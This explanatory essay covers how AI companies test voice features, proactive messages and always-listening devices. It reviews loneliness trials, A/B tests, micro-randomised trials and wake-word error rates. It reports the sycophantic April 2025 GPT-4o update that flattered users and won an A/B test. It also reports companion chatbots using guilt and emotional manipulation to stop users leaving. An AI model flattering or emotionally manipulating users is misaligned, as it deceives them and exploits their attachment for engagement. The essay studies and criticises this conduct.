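The finding that heavier users did worse appears in both versions of the paper. It is the easiest one to misread because Fang and colleagues assigned the modes and topics at random, but people chose how long to talk. More time with a chatbot might have made them lonelier, lonely people might have talked for longer, or something else, such as an illness that kept them at home, might have caused both.

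The researchers did adjust for how lonely each person was at the start. This removes the simplest problem, that the heavy users were lonelier all along. It can't account for anything that changed during the four weeks, and questionnaire scores are too imprecise for the adjustment to remove every initial difference.

Evidence from outside the trial suggests that the link between isolation and chatbot use runs in both directions. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed the same people every four months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Feeling less socially connected also predicted more use, but more use didn't predict a significant further loss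 of connection.

This study wasn't randomised either, so some other cause could still explain the pattern. A major life event is one obvious candidate, but it looks unlikely, because PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that people who had been through one did not go on to use chatbots more. It also reports that between 26 and 30 per cent of participants were using chatbots socially at each survey.

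Researchers would have to randomise how long people use voice to find out how that time affects them. OpenAI is well placed to do this because it already sets daily voice allowances. It could randomly assign consenting subscribers a daily limit of either one hour or three and compare their loneliness after several months. The limit would affect only those who talk for more than an hour a day, but these heavy users are the group of interest.

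### What the trial held fixed

The trial largely fixed how often people used ChatGPT and what they talked about. The researchers told everyone to use it for five minutes every day and gave two thirds of them a topic. Average use was only 5.32 minutes a day, and the text group fell short of five. The instructions probably kept many people going who would otherwise have stopped, and may have hidden a difference between voice and text in how often people come back.

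The heaviest user in this trial averaged 27.65 minutes a day, far below the current three-hour allowance on ChatGPT Plus. Results from five-minute conversations, or even from the trial's heaviest users, are a poor guide to the effects on someone who spends the evening talking to a model.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less with other people. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether the chatbot caused either change, and Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both. This matters for voice because some of the people voice attracts, such as those who find typing hard, may never have used ChatGPT before. For them, the relevant comparison is between talking to ChatGPT and whatever they did previously.

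The timing of the questionnaires is another weakness. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot, since people can't easily report being dependent on something they haven't used. If voice made people more attached in the first few days, adjusting for that first measurement would remove part of the effect from the estimate. Four weeks is also a short time to study a habit that might take months to displace friendships.

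More than 60 per cent of those who enrolled didn't finish. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they would no longer be comparable at the end if the people who disliked the voice left and the people who disliked typing stayed.

The results don't cover children or teenagers, and they apply to a voice system that OpenAI has since replaced. Full-duplex speech might make conversations longer or users more attached, but the 2025 data can't show whether it does either. A company could reuse the study design with the new system at modest cost. Ideally, the trial would include a text group using a chatbot with the same personality, and participants wouldn't be told how much to talk.

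### Chatbots compared with games and people

Other trials fill one of these gaps by comparing a chatbot with a different activity. A 2026 trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Folk, Dunn and two colleagues tested whether a random human peer reduces loneliness better than a highly supportive chatbot. The abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, describes the trial as preregistered, meaning the team recorded its plans before collecting the data.

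Lila Metko summarises what appears to be the same trial in the newsletter BrainPost. Participants did their assigned task every day for 14 days. One group messaged another person, one messaged the chatbot, and a control group did neither. Only those who messaged a person became less lonely. Positive mood followed a similar pattern, but negative mood fell in both messaging groups compared with the control group.

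The difference between mood and loneliness matters when a company chooses what to measure, because a survey that asked only whether people felt less bad after two weeks would have made the chatbot look effective. People also behaved as though they could tell the difference. When the researchers left the chats open for another week, the share who kept talking to their human partner was more than double the share who kept talking to the chatbot.

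The result fits the later version of the voice trial, in which no version of the chatbot differed clearly from the others. It also gives some reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the small fall in loneliness that Fang and colleagues saw across all their groups.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes another trial, in which people either chatted with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or played word games for three weeks. The researchers wanted to know whether regular conversations with the chatbot would help or harm people's relationships with others. They also predicted that lonelier people would come to see the chatbot as more human, which would make them the group to monitor most closely.

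*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives further details of what appears to be the same trial, which had 183 participants and lasted 21 days. A follow-up four weeks after the trial ended found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

This result doesn't rule out that companion chatbots are addictive for some people, since a trial with fewer than 100 people in each group would probably include few of those most at risk. It does show why studies of extra use need a comparison group. If the researchers had studied only the Replika group, they might have mistaken continued chatting after the trial for a sign of addiction. By the same reasoning, the extra 1.81 minutes a day with ChatGPT's engaging voice are not in themselves a harm.

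The results of one randomised study seem to conflict with those of the trial of human and chatbot partners. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study of 120 college students with severe loneliness. Researchers randomly split them into two groups and had one use Replika for psychological support and help with their studies, under a detailed plan that included regularly telling the chatbot how they felt. The article reports that Replika eased this group's loneliness.

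Both results could be true. The students were severely lonely, so they had more room to improve than the moderately lonely participants in the ChatGPT trial. The students also followed a structured programme, which is more like a course of treatment than ordinary app use. The benefit may also depend on what the comparison group did, because talking to a chatbot can help more than having nobody to talk to but less than talking to a stranger. The student study is some evidence that voice could help isolated people, but weak evidence about the effects of releasing a voice feature to everyone without a structured programme.

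For a launch decision, the most useful control group is one that carries on as normal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* mentions an earlier experiment by Chandra and colleagues in which the control participants used AI and the internet as they usually would. For many people, normal life now includes text chatbots, social media and time with friends, and a new feature will take time from all of these.

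None of these trials isolates persistent memory, although the same method could test it. A company could randomly split volunteers into four equal groups that have voice, memory, both or neither. Comparing the groups would show whether memory makes people more attached to a voice. The trial would need to run for much longer than 28 days to give the memories time to build up.

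## Staged releases and product experiments, with proactive messages as the example

A company with hundreds of millions of users can run a randomised trial without recruiting volunteers. It turns a feature on for some users, leaves it off for others, and compares the two groups, which is called an A/B test. In a staged release, the company gives the feature to a growing share of users, often chosen at random, and measures the effects as it goes.

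Software usually assigns accounts to groups by converting each account's ID into an effectively random number. To start with 1 per cent of users, the company turns the feature on for accounts whose numbers fall in the lowest hundredth of the range and uses another hundredth as the control group. If it likes the results after a week or two, it raises the share to 5 per cent, then 20, and so on.

Participants in the 28-day voice trial were told to use ChatGPT every day. In an A/B test, people decide whether to try a feature and how much to use it, so the result includes changes in exposure. The company should compare everyone it offered the feature, including those who ignored the offer, with everyone it didn't. If it looks only at people who turned the feature on, it is again comparing people who made different choices.

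What the company learns depends on which outcomes it compares. Suppose it starts sending proactive messages, and users open the app on 4.4 days a week instead of 4. The messages may have been useful or hard to ignore, and the company can't tell which from the number of days.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Although the update changed the model rather than a deployment feature, a company would run much the same user experiments on a feature.

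OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed model updates. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in informal "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Then it ran a small A/B test and examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

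The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the positive signals from users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, made people more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but if the newspaper's sources are right, some staff had identified the problem before the launch.

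The flaw may even have helped HH win, since people may well return more often to a chatbot that praises them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which it believes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of ratings in the A/B test, so a model trained partly to please raters was likely to do well.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI said memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. An experiment could have tested whether memory did harm only in combination with the other changes, by comparing the eight versions made by turning each of these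 three changes on or off.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that these included GG. The rollback was quick, but it returned users to a version that still had the problem. The A/B test compared HH only with GG, so it couldn't show that GG was safe either.

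OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Three days later it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let some users opt in to trying updates early. It also promised to block launches over issues such as deception or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good.

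That last commitment matters most, because the pressure to increase use continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025 and linked to a memo that listed the company's goals. One was to raise daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A team with that target has a reason to count extra use as a success, whatever caused it.

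### Messages meant to bring people back

The whole purpose of proactive messages may be to get people to use a product more often. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots made with its AI Studio software to contact users first, citing documents from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm working on the project. According to the documents, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the work would provide value for users and help "improve re-engagement and user retention". In one example, a film-themed bot asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks.

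Meta confirmed its test of proactive chatbot messages, and heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* describes the limits it set. A bot may follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user started, and only if the user sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user doesn't answer the first follow-up, the bot sends no more. Engadget adds that the bots should avoid sensitive topics unless the user has raised them.

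These limits protect people who have lost interest, but they do much less for someone who answers every time, since each reply could make that person eligible for another message. The people who always answer probably include some of the most attached users, and they would look like the best results in a test that measured only retention.

The Harvard paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies a related tactic, in which a companion chatbot tries to stop a user from leaving. The researchers first audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each bot and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and classified them by hand. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the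 user would miss something. The rates ran from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, had none.

In a later experiment, 1,161 American adults each chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

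| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, but enjoyment didn't explain the increase. In a sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, and some were angry.

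A company that tracked only time spent and intention to quit would choose the "one more thing" reply. It produced the most extra use, and its score for intention to quit was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye's. But people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, which the company could detect by adding a survey question about manipulation.

The experiment is limited evidence of harm. An extra 82 seconds is not much, and a promise to say one more thing practically requires an answer. The chats were also single paid sessions with an unfamiliar bot. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking, and suggest that a brief chat may be too short to produce guilt, though a longer relationship might. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, found that companions often expressed their own needs, which made users feel responsible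 for the companions. One companion constantly asked a user to reassure him that she loved him.

Most published studies of assistants that message users first are small and examine whether people find the help acceptable. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) followed 12 graduate students who used a proactive planning coach for two weeks. The 20 people who tried the assistant in *ProAgent* (2025) preferred concrete information, such as arrival times, to general offers of help, which often felt like interruptions.

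The timing of a proactive message may matter as much as its content. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a two-week study of 18 users who accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate, such as after expressing frustration. They may have accepted more often because they needed help at those moments or because frustration made them easier to persuade, so a high acceptance rate doesn't establish that a message helped them.

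A more recent experiment, *Is That Clear?* (2026), tested assistants that ask clarifying questions before answering. Participants felt better understood, were more satisfied and asked for fewer changes afterwards. The questions also changed how they engaged with and relied on the answers. The paper recommends measuring whether users check and question answers less when the assistant takes more initiative. It would be useful to measure this as well as satisfaction when testing an assistant that sends emails or buys things before the user asks.

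### Randomising each message

An A/B test of proactive messages shows whether the whole feature changes people's lives, but not which messages help. A micro-randomised trial, which researchers developed for health apps, randomises each message separately. Whenever the software has a message it could send, it chooses at random whether to send or withhold it, then measures the same outcome either way:

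effect of a message = average outcome after sending − average outcome after withholding

Each person contributes to both averages many times, so these trials can produce useful results with a few hundred people. *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions* describes HeartSteps, a trial in which the app could randomise each participant up to 210 times in 42 days. The rules can exclude moments when a message would be unsafe. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs, describes a hypothetical trial that never sends a prompt to someone who is driving.

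In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) used the method with Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At 8 pm each day for 30 days, the app gave each of 349 users a 60 per cent chance of receiving a notification. Users opened the app within an hour on about 13 per cent of the evenings with a notification and 3.6 per cent of those without. After adjustment, a notification made users 3.5 times as likely to open the app in that hour.

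The difference shrank from 9 percentage points after an hour to 6.7 points after 24 hours, at about 35 per cent against 28 per cent. Roughly a quarter of the people who responded quickly would therefore have opened the app later anyway. A company that measured only the first hour would overstate how much extra use its messages cause.

Bell and colleagues also assigned some users to a daily notification at a fixed time and others to none. The median user stopped using the app after 11 days with the fixed or random notifications, and after 7 days with none. The difference wasn't significant, but this part of the trial was too small to settle the question. The team had wanted 2,000 participants in total and analysed 566.

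The trial also could not show whether notifications helped people drink less, because users' diary entries were too unreliable. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages improved mood. Each day for 60 days, a system chose at random to send each of 373 adults one of six kinds of mental health tip or no tip. Three hours later, it asked them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. None of the six kinds improved mood by more than 0.06 points on average, and none of these average effects was significant. Some kinds of tip did seem to help people in poorer health when sent in the morning, a result worth testing again.

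In the larger trial from which these participants came, symptoms of depression fell by 25 per cent over the 60 days, but the groups that received tips did not differ significantly from the control group, which received none. People often sign up for help when they feel bad, and many would have improved anyway. Without the random choices, the programme could therefore have looked very effective.

An AI company could use this method to measure benefit and unwanted use together. Suppose an assistant wants to send either alerts about bills or personal check-ins, such as a question about last week's argument with a sister. Its maker randomly withholds half of each kind. The next evening it records the minutes of use since the message was due, and asks whether the time was well spent. In this invented result, each figure is the difference between sending and withholding:

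| Message | Extra minutes of use | Share saying the time was well spent |
|---|---|---|
| Bill alert | +1 | +4 percentage points |
| Personal check-in | +6 | −3 percentage points |

If the company chose by minutes of use alone, it would keep the check-ins and might drop the alerts. If it used both measures, it would keep the alerts and drop the check-ins. It would need to ask the question every evening, even when it had withheld a message, because only people who received a message can say whether they liked it. The question is itself an unrequested message, so the company should keep it short and ask it the same way each time.

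This design is much less suited to measuring emotional reliance. *MCMTC* explains that micro-randomised trials are for short-term effects, such as what happens in the next three hours. A user who receives half of all check-ins may already have come to expect them, so an evening without one is different from not having the feature. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) gives a way to model longer-term effects in these trials. A simpler solution is to keep a separate group that gets no messages, as Bell and colleagues did. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* instead describes two successive trials of a version of the mental health app Wysa for people with chronic pain. The first will test the app with and without timed prompts for four weeks, and the second will be a 12-week micro-randomised trial.

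### How many people a test needs

Fairly small tests can detect effects on minutes spent or daily use because nearly every user contributes information, but serious harms are rarer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Suppose a company wants to know whether proactive messages would raise that to 0.18 per cent. Across 1.2 billion weekly users, the increase would be 360,000 people.

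The company might accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the messages have no effect, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. With p₁ as the old rate and p₂ as the new one, the standard formula is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. With p₁ = 0.0015 and p₂ = 0.0018, the test needs about 287,000 people per group, or 574,000 in total. That is less than a tenth of a per cent of OpenAI's users, but a start-up with 50,000 customers could not run the test. With 5,000 people per group, the expected counts would be 7.5 and 9 cases, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

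In practice the company may need many more people. If an automated classifier wrongly flags another 0.15 per cent of people in both groups, the company would be comparing 0.30 with 0.33 per cent and would need about 548,000 people per group. Low take-up can increase the number further, even without those false flags. If only a fifth of people offered the messages turn them on, and only they are affected, the average rise shrinks from 0.03 to 0.006 percentage points, and the company would need about 6.7 million people per group.

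To avoid that dilution, the company could give the feature only to people who ask for it, with a random half getting it straight away and the rest three months later. This brings the number back down if the people who ask start from the same 0.15 per cent. The result would apply only to people who want the feature, though, so the company would learn little about the effect of making it the default for everyone.

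### Consent and stopping rules

People in an ordinary A/B test often don't know they are in one. That is easier to defend when the test changes the colour of a button than when it sends messages that might make a lonely person dependent on a chatbot. Even a short experiment can upset people. One participant in the Harvard experiment on goodbyes later wrote on Reddit that the bot was like a former partner who had threatened suicide if the participant left.

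Asking for consent reduces the number of participants and changes who takes part. In the Drink Less trial, 40 per cent of users didn't consent, which was one reason the trial fell short of its target. People who volunteer to try new features early, as in OpenAI's opt-in tests, are probably more enthusiastic than most. A company could ask for specific consent to experiments on wellbeing, let people leave at any time, and compare the age and past use of those who agreed with those of everyone else. It would have good reason to exclude children and anyone who had recently talked about suicide. But then the test couldn't show that the feature is safe for these groups, so the company shouldn't use the result to justify launching it to them.

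The company should also decide in advance what would end the test. If it checks the results five times at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check brings the overall chance back to 5 per cent. The company should require less evidence to stop the test for serious harm than to declare success, because pausing a harmless feature for two weeks does little damage. Some events, such as a proactive message that appears to have encouraged someone to hurt themselves, are too serious to wait for statistics. A person with the authority to turn the feature off should review such a case the same day.

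A slower release gives these rules time to work, but only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI took two days to release the April 2025 update to everyone. Releasing it to 5 per cent of users for a month would have exposed far fewer people, but the existing metrics might have looked good throughout. Much of the warning came from the public, after a very large number of people had tried the model at once.

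### Effects that take longer than the test

A two-week A/B test can't measure a habit that takes six months to form. One remedy is to launch the feature but withhold it from a small random group for a year. If 1 per cent of 1.2 billion users went without proactive messages, the company would have a comparison group of 12 million, enough to detect quite small changes in rare problems. The company would have to refuse users in that group who ask for the feature, or at least record who got it and still count them in their original group.

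Another approach is to have existing users stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group was less lonely and socialised more than the one-day group. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that AI assistants may displace human contact even when people use them for work.

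The experiment removed all AI, so it can't show which feature was responsible. It also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. A company could run a narrower version by turning off only proactive messages for a random half of consenting users who have received them for six months. People would have less to give up, so more heavy users might agree to take part.

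## Measurements of accidental activation and continuous listening

A device with hands-free activation can start a session by mistake and upload the voices of people who don't know it is there. Researchers who count sessions in an experiment assume that someone meant to start each one. A company can measure accidental activations without recruiting users by playing hours of speech to the device and counting how often it responds.

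### How wake-word detection works

The small detector that checks for a wake word runs on the device because, as *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) explains, checking in a data centre would mean uploading speech continuously.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered a first-generation Amazon Echo to see how it detected its wake word. The detector scored each possible wake word from 0 to 1. Above 0.57, the Echo lit up and began uploading sound. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it classed the sound as a near miss and uploaded nothing. The upload threshold fell to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call.

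If a wake-word detector gives a score of 0.5 both to someone softly saying "Alexa" and to an actor on television saying "a lesson", no threshold can accept the first and reject the second. Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* describes the same trade-off, in which a higher threshold causes fewer false activations but more missed requests.

Extra checks can reduce both kinds of error. When the Echo's detector accepted a sound, a larger model in Amazon's cloud checked it again and stopped the upload if it found no wake word. By then, Amazon had received one or two seconds of audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the cloud model also wrongly detected a wake word, the upload could easily last 10 seconds or more. Apple uses further checks for Siri, including one that checks whether the device's enrolled user spoke the wake phrase and one that analyses the whole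 utterance to filter out false activations.

### False activations per hour

Engineers commonly report two error rates:

false activation rate = false activations ÷ hours of background speech

missed-request rate = wake words missed ÷ wake words spoken to the device

At 0.05 false activations per hour, a device exposed to 16 hours of speech a day would activate falsely 0.8 times a day, or 800,000 times a day across a million devices. If each owner also made five deliberate requests a day, about one session in seven would be accidental. A company that has just launched hands-free activation should remove accidental sessions from its usage figures before concluding that people like the feature.

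Either rate means little without the other, because a developer can improve one while worsening the other by moving the threshold. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares models at 0.1 false activations per hour, while *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) allows up to 0.5 when choosing its threshold. The second limit would permit eight false activations a day in the example above. But the 2026 test plays short clips of speech back to back with no silence between them, so an hour of it contains more talking than an hour in most homes.

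Noise raises the missed-request rate. In the 2025 paper's laboratory tests, the detector missed 26.7 per cent of wake words with an ordinary microphone signal when the noise was ten times as powerful as the voice. Noise cancellation cut that to 0.1 per cent. When the noise was about 32 times as powerful as the voice, the detector missed 71.2 per cent without noise cancellation and 2.8 per cent with it. The maker of a product that works well in a quiet office may therefore be tempted to lower the detection threshold for kitchens, where there is also more background talk to set it off.

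The rule of three applies to hours as well as to prompts. A device that never activates falsely in 24 hours of speech could still have a true rate as high as 0.125 per hour, or three in 24 hours. To rule out a rate above 0.05 per hour, a tester needs 60 hours of speech without a false activation.

### Smart speakers and television

Two teams published large tests of smart speakers in 2020. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of audio from 12 television shows to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where one of the speakers wasn't on sale. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers checked the subtitles for the wake word.

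The researchers' highest rate, 0.95 false activations per hour, came from an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during a single show, *Riverdale*. Across all the shows, the Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana, had the most false activations in the American tests, with 54 different ones. The researchers counted an activation once even if it happened in both rounds, so the Invoke's average was between 0.20 and 0.40 per hour.

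Apple's HomePod stayed active the longest. A quarter of its false activations lasted at least 7 seconds and a tenth at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture a sentence or two of a private conversation.

Most false activations happened in fewer than a quarter of the times the same audio was played, so a company that plays its test audio once will miss many of them. The Echo Dots also became less likely to respond to some of the same clips between November 2019 and February 2020. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon's system was adapting to what it received. If so, a company that reuses its test audio may measure how well the device has adapted to that audio.

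Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with light sensors taped over the indicator lights. They played 12 day-long samples of television, news and people reading aloud, and a thirteenth recorded at dinner parties in real homes. They ran every sample twice and replayed each suspected false activation ten times to confirm it. The table gives the confirmed false activations for the English wake words. The hourly rates are approximate because each sound counts once, even though the team played it repeatedly.

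| Wake word | TV, news and reading (288 hours) | Per hour | Dinner parties (24 hours) | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Alexa | 99 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Computer | 77 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Amazon | 57 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.42 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| OK Google | 16 | 0.06 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.04 |

The ranking of the assistants changes with the kind of speech. Cortana activated by accident far more often than the others with television, news and reading, but only once at the dinner parties. The Google speaker's rate was about five times as high at the parties as in the other recordings, even though the guests spoke less. It activated only seven times there, but at its usual rate it would have activated once or twice. A company that tests only with television could therefore badly misjudge how often a speaker will activate in a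 home full of people talking.

The ranking also depends on what a tester counts. For most wake words, about half of the false activations also passed the cloud check, but only 8 of Cortana's 197 did. The Cortana speaker lit up by mistake more often than any other in the group, but it was among those that least often went on to a longer upload. Xiaomi's speaker seemed to send near misses to the cloud for a second check without lighting up, so testers should record network traffic as well as lights.

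The software on these speakers dates from 2019 and 2020, so the results are not estimates for today's devices. The 2025 and 2026 papers on wake words test detection models on recorded audio, not finished products in people's homes. Repeating the 2020 experiments on a current speaker would be inexpensive, and a company could do it for every software update.

An hourly rate of false activations also doesn't measure how private the captured speech is, so a device with a low rate can still record very private speech. In 2019, a contract worker who reviewed Siri recordings said they included conversations between doctors and patients, business deals and sexual encounters, according to Biometric Update's *Apple contractors hear private moments while investigating accidental Siri activations*.

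### Deciding who is speaking to whom

A wake word makes errors easy to define, since a person either said the phrase or didn't. In an open full-duplex session, the system has to determine whether a question such as "What time does it start?" is meant for it or for someone else in the room.

Even wake-word devices seem to make some judgements of this kind. In the shows that Dubois and colleagues played, characters said "computer" 60 times, but speakers with that wake word responded to only 12. The researchers took this as a sign that manufacturers try to make speakers ignore wake words spoken out of context. A system without a wake word must rely on context alone, such as who is speaking and whether the question follows from the assistant's last answer.

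A tester could measure how well an assistant recognizes when it is being addressed by using recordings of household conversation in which people have labelled the intended listener of every sentence. The two error rates would be the number of false responses per hour of speech meant for others and the share of sentences meant for the assistant that it ignores. OpenAI's July system card for GPT-Live gives neither rate and doesn't score timing.

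Some of these mistakes matter more when the assistant has other features. A spoken interruption is a nuisance, but an assistant with access to email might act on "just tell them we're not coming", said as a joke to a friend. An assistant with persistent memory might save a visitor's remark about an illness as a fact about the owner and use it in answers months later. Tests of hands-free activation should therefore check what the assistant says, does and stores when it responds by mistake.

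### Wearables and bystanders

Some wearable devices listen to conversations to summarise them, without anyone addressing the device. Amazon announced two in October 2026. The Bee Frontier is worn on the body and the Bee Eclipse attaches to a smartphone (Shukla, *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You*, 2026). Apple's Siri Recap takes notes on conversations throughout the day on the newest Apple Watch models. Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026) reports that the feature reached developers in a test version in early November.

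The rate of false activation is a poor measure of the risk these products pose to bystanders, because they are designed to pick up other people's speech. If a million people each wore one and spent the day near five others who hadn't agreed to it, the devices could process the speech of up to 5 million bystanders a day without malfunctioning.

Both companies have built in safeguards. Amazon says it keeps no audio from the Bee devices and that nobody, including Amazon, can access the data while the system processes a conversation, according to the Ukrainian report *Нові пристрої зі штучним інтелектом можуть наражати користувачів на небезпеку* (Сизов, 2026). The devices also shut off automatically in some circumstances and remind wearers to ask permission.

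Siri Recap is opt-in, and the wearer can limit it to certain times or places. It stores no audio and produces a short summary instead of a transcript. The summary doesn't label who said what, though it may include names mentioned in conversation. The system is designed to leave out financial data and some other sensitive details, but Apple warns that the filter may miss some. Users under 18 can't turn the feature on.

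These measures mostly protect the wearer's data from Apple, Amazon and hackers. They do much less for a friend who talks about their marriage and doesn't want the wearer to have a written note of it. Apple's age limit applies to the wearer, so it doesn't keep a child's words out of a parent's summary.

Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, objects that Bee's consent prompt and indicator light alert the wearer but not the people nearby, as Bishop reports in *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (2026). Siri Recap also gives people nearby no cue, as Rijo reports in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (2026). Live Rewind, a separate Apple feature that shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, does play a chime, even if the watch is on silent.

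A reminder to ask permission helps only if the wearer asks. In an account carried by the local broadcaster KION, a reporter who tried several such gadgets was used to asking permission in interviews but found it odd to record a game night with friends. The Bee app later gave a useful reminder to book movers, then suggested that a remark about moving house showed anxiety about "stability". A device that makes such guesses about its owner could also make them about a guest, who would have no chance to correct them.

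Apple says Siri Recap concentrates on the conversation most audible to the wearer, using signals such as how long and how clearly people speak. That should filter out most passers-by, but it might still capture two colleagues talking at the next desk while the wearer reads in silence. Apple's support page gives no error rate. An outside tester could measure the error rate by having volunteers mention invented facts near a wearer who isn't taking part in the conversation, then counting how many appear in the summary. The tester could also check the lights and chimes by asking the volunteers whether they had noticed the device.

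### Support messages without a screen

Hands-free use also weakens safeguards that rely on a display. During a GPT-Live call, ChatGPT can show support resources as text, but a driver shouldn't read them, and someone with the phone in a pocket won't see them. The problem would be greater on a device with no display, such as the smart speaker OpenAI is reportedly developing (Mirchandani, *OpenAI's first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker*, 2026).

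Suppose the system shows a link to a crisis line on screen in 10,000 calls a week, and a quarter of those callers aren't looking. The company's logs would record 10,000 successful interventions, although 2,500 callers saw nothing. A system-level test that checks only whether the link appeared would also count those 2,500 calls as successes. OpenAI's July card doesn't report how many callers see or use the on-screen text.

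Reading the message aloud instead also causes problems. Few people can memorise a phone number while driving, so the assistant would do better to offer to place the call. Anyone within earshot of a spoken message about suicide or domestic violence would learn what the user has been discussing, which could be dangerous if an abusive partner is in the next room. The assistant could first ask whether it's a good time to talk, which reveals nothing if someone overhears.

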